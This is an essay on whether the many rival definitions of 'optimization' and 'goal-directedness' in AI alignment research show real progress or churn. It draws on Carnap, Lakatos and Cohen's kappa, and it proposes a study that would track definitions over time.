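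Other disagreements would probably survive more reading time. Baig and colleagues attributed 23 per cent to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and another 21 per cent to researchers giving different weight to importance, novelty and ease. Experiments can settle the factual disagreements, but they can't settle whether a thermostat optimizes, and people who disagree about that may want the word "optimize" for different purposes.

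The test therefore gives some support to Carlsmith's worry, but it can't show how well anyone judges definitions. All the proposals were for experiments, and since nobody carried them out, the right answer was whatever a confident researcher preferred. Agreement between judges is only one possible sign of good judgement. Definitions may be easier to judge in one respect, because people can try them on particular cases. Almost everyone who has considered the bottle cap agrees, without needing a theory, that it isn't an optimizer, but they find it much harder to agree on what to do with a definition that gets such a case wrong. Yudkowsky's bare score has been available since 2008, so lack of time doesn't explain why people still haven't decided whether to keep it.

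## What evidence would tell exploration from churn?

A field is exploring only if its later definitions improve on the earlier ones or clarify how they are related. The best-known account of what makes a definition an improvement is in the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's 1950 book *Logical Foundations of Probability*.

### Carnap's four criteria

Carnap used "explication" to mean replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. He thought the new concept should be similar enough to the old one to be used in most of the same cases. It should have exact rules of use and preferably be simple. Above all, it should be fruitful, meaning that people can use it to state many general laws or, in logic, to prove many theorems.

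Carnap's example was "fish". In everyday speech the word could cover almost any animal that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists introduced a narrower concept, roughly cold-blooded vertebrates with gills, because they could make far more true generalizations about the animals it covered. Carnap approved of giving up much of the similarity to the everyday concept in return for fruitfulness.

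In *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015) argue that similarity and fruitfulness are always in tension. People learn something from a new concept only where it differs from the old one, so the new concept is meant to differ somewhat. If so, a counterexample isn't enough to reject a definition. Flint's definition counts a ball in a bowl as an optimizing system, which some readers think is wrong. Flint could answer as the zoologists did, provided that somebody can state general truths about balls, trees and chess programs that don't hold for everything else.

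People can also repeat the process, and Dutilh Novaes and Reck trace one such series through ancient Greece. It began with debates in Plato's Academy. Aristotle wrote rules for a debating game, then defined a deductive argument, and finally built a formal system of arguments with two premises. Each step was more exact and covered fewer arguments. The definition left out arguments by analogy, and the formal system left out any sentence that doesn't fit one of four patterns, such as "All A is B". A historian can say what each step gained and lost. If alignment researchers are exploring, they should be able to give a similar account of the steps from Yudkowsky's score to Flint's basins.

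Carnap also advised people to clarify the concept they were replacing before they started, by giving examples of the uses they did and didn't have in mind. In 1990 John Etchemendy criticized Alfred Tarski's definition of logical consequence for missing the "intuitive notion", but never said exactly what that notion was. Dutilh Novaes and Reck think this held up the debate that followed. Anyone who complains that a definition misses what "optimization" really means could cause the same trouble.

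### Does a clear concept have to be formal?

In 2021, a critic commented on Adam Shimi's post about conceptual and applied alignment research that someone who is no longer confused about a concept should need little further effort to formalize it, and that failing to do so is a warning sign. Shimi replied that success depends on the application. People need a formal definition to write the concept into a program, but perhaps most uses require less. Alignment researchers had found ideas such as deception and convergent subgoals valuable without fully formalizing them.

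The critic then conceded that people can make progress without formalizing anything, and that a formal model can miss the point or be one that nobody needs. But the critic argued that a completely clarified concept will, almost by definition, have a natural formal version, so trying to write it tests the researcher's understanding even if the resulting program does nothing useful. Shimi agreed with almost all of this, including that anyone who has totally clarified a concept should be able to write it down as a mathematical model or a program. He maintained only that a partial clarification can be useful too.

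They concluded that a concept nobody can formalize is unfinished but not necessarily worthless. A formal version doesn't prove the work is finished either. The critic had cited three formal projects, and Shimi replied that only one of them, John Wentworth's work on abstraction, was thought to have completely clarified its concept. Less than two years later, Chan, Lang and Jenner found that Wentworth's theorems did not support his main claims.

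Shimi had warned about this danger earlier that month in *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021), which describes a researcher who is tired of vague arguments, rushes to an ad hoc formula, and then studies the formula instead of the concept. Shimi had done this himself with goal-directedness, as Wentworth had pointed out. One remedy is a pre-mortem, in which you assume that your definition is wrong and look for where it fails. Shimi had searched for cases in which his definition barely distinguished a goal from its opposite.

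He advised researchers to build several toy models, contradictory if possible, so that they can't simply pick a favourite and can see where their intuitions conflict. He also suggested formalizing the concept for one application at a time. A commenter added that people must then try other applications and unify the results, and did not expect to clarify a concept well with fewer than three applications. The commenter compared this to triangulating a point on a map, and looked for uses that are as different as possible but still seem to involve the same thing.

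This advice is the most direct support anyone has given for having competing definitions, because it recommends producing them on purpose. But it also recommends unifying them afterwards, so it justifies the rival definitions of "optimization" only if somebody is trying to unify them.

### Builders and breakers

*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (Demski, 2022) describes a procedure for criticizing proposals, which Abram Demski took from the Alignment Research Center's work on getting AI systems to report what they know:

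1. A Builder proposes a plan and argues that it is safe, stating every assumption.
2. A Breaker looks for a plausible situation in which one of the assumptions is false, or one in which they are all true and the plan still ends badly.
3. The Builder fills the hole with a more detailed argument or another explicit assumption, and the Breaker tries again.
4. If words such as "optimization" or "agent" keep coming up and nobody can judge the argument without knowing what they mean, the players have found the words they need to define.

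Demski thinks of this as a cooperative game in which one person can play both roles. A good counterexample rules out as many similar proposals as possible. The objections should also become more technical over time. If the Breaker can find only a technical fault, the plan is probably plausible on its own terms, since otherwise the Breaker should have found a more serious one.

Filan's bottle cap was a very good counterexample by this standard, because it counted against a whole family of definitions. Readers of Flint's essay raised narrower objections. One pointed out that some programs solve a problem by algebra, without approaching the answer in steps. Another replied that the computer still passes through a series of states while running the program, but questioned Flint's requirement that the target set be smaller than the basin of attraction. The reader didn't know what "smaller" meant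 if the target had only one configuration fewer. This objection is technical but serious, because nearly anything might qualify if a difference of one is enough.

A commenter objected to the whole procedure, arguing that people who keep assuming each speculative danger is real will limit themselves to a small, contorted set of solutions, when they might have learned from an experiment how likely the danger was. Demski answered that the Builder is free to make that argument, though he allowed that people may treat counterexamples as more decisive than they are. With definitions, the corresponding risk is a growing list of exceptions, like the one Lakatos's pupils attached to "polyhedron".

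The procedure implies that if the field is exploring, objections in old forum discussions should be narrower for later definitions than for earlier ones. If it is churning, people will keep making the same broad objections to each new proposal.

### Progressive and degenerating programmes

Lakatos later proposed a way to judge a series of theories together, which he called a research programme in a 1970 essay. Its supporters refuse to give up a central core of ideas, and they adjust their other assumptions when something goes wrong. The programme is progressive if these adjustments lead to new predictions and some of them come true. Newton's followers, for example, correctly predicted the return of Halley's comet in 1758 and the position of Neptune in 1846. A programme is degenerating if its supporters only adjust it to fit what they already know.

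By analogy, changing a definition of "optimization" just to exclude bottle caps is a degenerating move. The change is progressive if the new definition also helps researchers prove a theorem or predict what an unfamiliar system will do. The analogy is imperfect because a definition yields predictions only when combined with a theory.

Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's standard is empty without a time limit, since a degenerating programme can always recover. For example, William Prout suggested in 1815 that the atomic weights of the elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's atomic weight, about 35.5, seemed to refute him until chemists discovered isotopes a century later. Lakatos set no time limit. He thought people could rationally stay with a degenerating programme as long as they did not deny its poor public record. Writers on the Alignment Forum could meet this modest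 condition without agreeing on any definition.

### Six things an outsider could observe

An outsider can look for six signs. The last column lists the defences of competing definitions that each sign bears on most.

| What to look for | If the field is exploring | If it is churning | Defences it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions retired | People give up some definitions and explain why | Old definitions stay in circulation beside new ones, or people forget them without giving a reason | Early stage, parallel search, informative failure |
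| Equivalences or implications proved | Somebody proves that two definitions agree, or under what conditions they do | Nobody knows how the definitions are related | Early stage, different purposes |
| Judges agreeing on fixed cases | Agreement rises over the years | Agreement stays about the same | Early stage; different purposes, if judges know the purpose |
| Use by people other than the author | Other people base results, experiments or tools on the definition | Other people only mention or criticize it | Parallel search, different purposes |
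| New predictions | Somebody uses the definition to predict something new, and it turns out to be true | People use the definition only to sort cases they already know | Early stage, parallel search |
| Failure conditions stated in advance | Authors name a result that would make them drop the definition, and keep their word | Authors answer every objection by reinterpreting the definition | Informative failure |

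The absence of a sign weakens some defences more than others. For example, if no definition were retired in twenty years, that would count against the defence that the field is at an early stage, but not against the defence that the definitions serve different purposes.

Most of the signs of exploration are also easy to produce. An author's close colleagues can use a definition out of politeness. A researcher can prove two definitions equivalent when both are too loose to exclude anything. The signs are most convincing when they require a sacrifice, as when a researcher gives up their own definition.

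### Why the number of definitions is no evidence

An observation favours exploration over churn only if it is more likely under exploration than under churn. The figures in this table are invented, and the last column shows how the evidence would change the view of someone who starts out thinking the two are equally likely.

| Observation | Chance if exploring | Chance if churning | Ratio | 50% belief in exploration becomes |
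|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are ten competing definitions | 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% |
| Somebody announces a retirement within ten years | 60% | 15% | 4 | 80% |
| Nobody announces one | 40% | 85% | 0.47 | 32% |

You would expect ten definitions from either exploration or churn, so neither critics nor defenders can use the number to show whether the field is confused or making normal progress.

An announcement that a definition has been retired is four times as likely under exploration as under churn, so it turns even odds into odds of four to one in favour of exploration. A sceptic who gave exploration a 20 per cent chance would move to 50 per cent. Strictly, no definition is retired under churn, but the chance of an announcement is still 15 per cent. An author may announce that a definition is retired while everyone else goes on using it, which can mislead an outsider.

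Observers could multiply the ratios for several signs only if the signs were independent. For example, one paper might prove that two definitions are equivalent and persuade people to drop the clumsier one, which would produce two signs but little more evidence than one.

### How to measure agreement

Raw agreement between judges can be misleading, because two people who answer at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

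kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two judges look at 100 systems, each calls half of them optimizers, and they agree on 80. If they had answered at random, they would have agreed on about 50, both saying yes to 25 and no to 25. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

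The choice of cases matters because a list made up mostly of obvious optimizers could produce high agreement that is no better than chance. Suppose that each judge instead calls 90 of the 100 systems optimizers, and they still agree about 80. They would have agreed about 82 by chance alone, so kappa is slightly below zero.

One can also measure agreement between definitions, as one would between judges. In the earlier table of verdicts on four objects, the search definition and Flint's agree about the bottle cap and the chess program but not about the thermostat or the ball. That is 50 per cent agreement where chance would give 37.5 per cent, for a kappa of 0.2. Four objects are far too few for the figure to mean much, but a longer list would show how serious the conflict is.

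Human judges who apply Yudkowsky's formula to the same numbers will always agree, whether or not they understand anything about optimization. Dutilh Novaes and Reck make a similar point about formulas in medicine. A formula always gives the same answer for the same input, whereas expert radiologists who look at the same chest X-ray on two different days contradict themselves in 20 per cent of cases. Agreement among people who share a definition shows that the definition is exact. To find out whether people are converging on a concept, researchers would have to give judges only the word and the purpose, and check whether agreement rises over the years.

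Two results from alignment research offer a comparison, though neither is about definitions. In *TASTE*, the safety researchers initially agreed 53 per cent of the time, which is a kappa of about 0.06 if chance agreement is 50 per cent. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, reports a kappa of 0.79 for an audit that scored eight alignment papers against a written rubric. Deciding whether a paper meets a stated standard seems much easier than deciding whether an idea is good, which is a reason to write down what counts as a retirement or a use before looking for either.

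### The record on "optimization"

No definition of "optimization" has clearly been given up, and people have continued to add distinctions. For example, *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a 2022 post listed on LessWrong's deconfusion page, separates systems that work out each answer afresh from systems that have learned a shortcut. *Optimisation Measures*, the sequel to the 2023 survey of ways to measure optimization, comes closest to retiring a definition. It sets out what a measure should do, reports an impossibility result, and presents evidence against the hope for a mathematical theory of optimization like Claude Shannon's theory of information, then makes its own proposals. It doesn't refute any particular definition, but it gives people a reason to stop looking for a theory like Shannon's.

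In the same line of work, John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* started from an idea he found in both Yudkowsky and Flint, that optimizing means pushing the world into a small set of states. He proposed that optimizing something means reducing the number of bits needed to describe it in a particular code, and showed that this is equivalent to maximizing expected utility.

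A small example shows how this works. Suppose that there are three outcomes, and an agent gives them utilities of 2, 1 and 1:

1. Raise two to the power of each utility, which gives 4, 2 and 2.
2. Divide by the total, 8, to turn these into probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.
3. An efficient code gives likelier outcomes shorter names. Here the names are 1, 2 and 2 bits long.
4. The length of each name is 3 minus the utility, so an agent that keeps the expected length as low as possible is also keeping its expected utility as high as possible.

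*Towards Measures of Optimisation* made the equivalence between utility and description length precise and found it less impressive than it looks. Changing from utility to description length is like adding a constant to every utility, which doesn't change what the agent does. The equivalence also doesn't provide a useful measure of optimization power in bits, because doubling every utility leaves the agent's preferences the same but, in one example, increases the gap between the best outcome and the others from one bit to two.

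It still connects the idea of a small target to the standard theory of rational choice. But it doesn't show that Yudkowsky's and Flint's definitions are equivalent, and it has no bearing on whether an optimizer must search.

The definitions have had some use. Dovetail acknowledges that the terminology has not settled and tries to use Flint's phrase "optimizing system" consistently. In a comment on *The ground of optimization*, one reader immediately built other concepts on Flint's definition, suggesting that an object solves a task if adding it to an environment produces an optimizing system whose target is the completed task. Hubinger and colleagues' vocabulary has spread much further, but people can talk about "mesa-optimizers" without relying on the search definition. A citation count would lump together people who borrow the word, people who criticize the definition and people whose results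 depend on it. Nobody seems to have separated these groups for any of the definitions.

Nobody seems to have given judges a fixed list of cases either. Yudkowsky built a version of the prediction test into *Measuring Optimization Power*. An observer uses some evidence to work out a supposed optimizer's goals and power, and should then be able to explain or predict more than that evidence, which Yudkowsky called an "epistemic profit". For example, someone who infers a stranger's goal from ten moves should be able to predict a good deal about the later ones. This is a sensible standard, but there is no well-known case of anyone using one of the rival definitions to predict something surprising about a real system. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem does set a testable limit, but it came before all of the definitions and did not depend on them.

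"Goal-directedness" may have the better record. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure for two standard kinds of mathematical model, gives algorithms for computing it, proves that it has certain desirable properties and reports small experiments. The measure adapts an existing method for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. Roughly, a system scores highly if assuming it pursues a certain goal makes its decisions much easier to predict. Yudkowsky's full test of 2008 included a similar condition. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and anyone can run the algorithms to find where they give silly answers.

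For "optimization", the evidence fits the informative-failure defence better than the parallel-search defence. People learned something from both Filan's counterexample and the impossibility result. But examples of people giving up their own definition because somebody else's worked better are hard to find, and a successful search should produce them.

### What studies of the literature have measured

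In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) collected alignment writing from several media and used an algorithm to group it by its text. They found that the field was growing quickly, with several subfields emerging in parallel. The group they called alignment foundations, which includes deconfusion, contained 988 articles. They studied articles, authors and topics, but not citations between forum posts. A large and growing literature is just as likely if the field is churning as if it is exploring, so the figure of 988, like a count of definitions, is not evidence for either.

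*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* used citations only to find papers. It began with about 350, gathered roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and used an AI model to pick out and summarize the ones about safety. The database now holds nearly 4,000 papers. The writer says blog posts are underrepresented and was working on adding them. It is also hard to judge from this database how well connected the field is, because most papers were included only for citing at least three of the original 350, which leaves out papers that ignore earlier work.

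Conference papers give an even more partial view, because most of the argument over definitions took place elsewhere. An AI model classified every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to mid-2026. It labelled 2,328 as AI safety papers, and only 27 of those as agent foundations.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps who writes papers with whom, on the grounds that citations are a noisy and imperfect sign of how people received an idea. That is reasonable for research that teams publish, but Yudkowsky, Filan, Demski and Flint each wrote alone. A map of co-authors would show no link between them, even though Flint's essay discusses both Filan's and Yudkowsky's ideas at length.

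In Navaie's pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations in a substantive way. Navaie coded all ten papers alone, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of papers with such a check runs from zero to 27.8 per cent. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and two coders, is under way. The pilot covered technical areas such as interpretability and safety testing rather than conceptual posts. If the pattern holds, writers on definitions are not unusual in having few people check their work. Admitting limitations is also much easier than stating a failure condition, which means naming a result that would make you give up the claim.

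### A study that would settle more

A better study would follow particular definitions over time. It could work like this:

1. Choose a few words, such as "optimization", "goal-directedness" and "corrigibility", and list every definition published before a fixed date. State publicly what will count as a retirement, a connection, a use and a prediction.
2. Collect the later posts, comments and papers that cite each definition. Two people sort the citations by whether the writer relies on the definition, connects it to another, criticizes it or merely mentions it. An AI model could do most of the sorting if people check a sample and report kappa.
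3. Give 60 cases to alignment researchers and to outsiders such as economists, biologists and control engineers. They judge each case first with only the word, then with a stated purpose, and finally with a definition.
4. Repeat the exercise with new judges after three years and again after six. Keep half of the cases secret, so that nobody can write a definition to fit them.
5. Sort citations in the same way for terms from other fields, including some that settled and some that did not. Psychologists' constructs would be a useful comparison. This would replace the invented chances of 60 and 15 per cent with estimates.

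Private research would distort the results. MIRI kept most of its work private after 2018, and AI companies don't publish everything. A definition could be in daily use inside a company while looking abandoned to everyone outside. The organizers could confidentially survey researchers about which definitions they had relied on in the past year, but they couldn't verify the answers.

The field is also small. If only a dozen people write about a word, a definition can look retired because one of them changed jobs, or widely adopted because three friends borrowed it. The study should therefore count separate groups, not people. It would also have few words to work with. On the invented figures, finding no retired definitions for any of three words would favour churn by nearly ten to one if the words were independent. But the same people write about all three, so the true ratio would be much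 closer to one.

Agreement among insiders has a similar problem. Insiders have read the same posts, and may agree about thermostats because they remember what Demski wrote. Agreement from outsiders who have never seen the forum, and have been told only the purpose, would be much better evidence that the concept has become clear.

Short deadlines are the hardest confounder. Researchers who expect dangerous AI within a few years may drop a promising definition because they have no time to develop it, or because they leave for policy work, as some at MIRI did. An observer who sees only that a definition has no successors might mistake this change of priorities for churn. The organizers could ask researchers why they stopped, and count a definition as retired only if their reason concerned the definition itself.

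Six years may also be too short. Soares described better concepts as the work of a new generation of researchers, and Prout's idea needed a century. A defender who expects such a delay should set a date before the study begins and say what should have happened by then. Otherwise no result could count for or against the early-stage defence.
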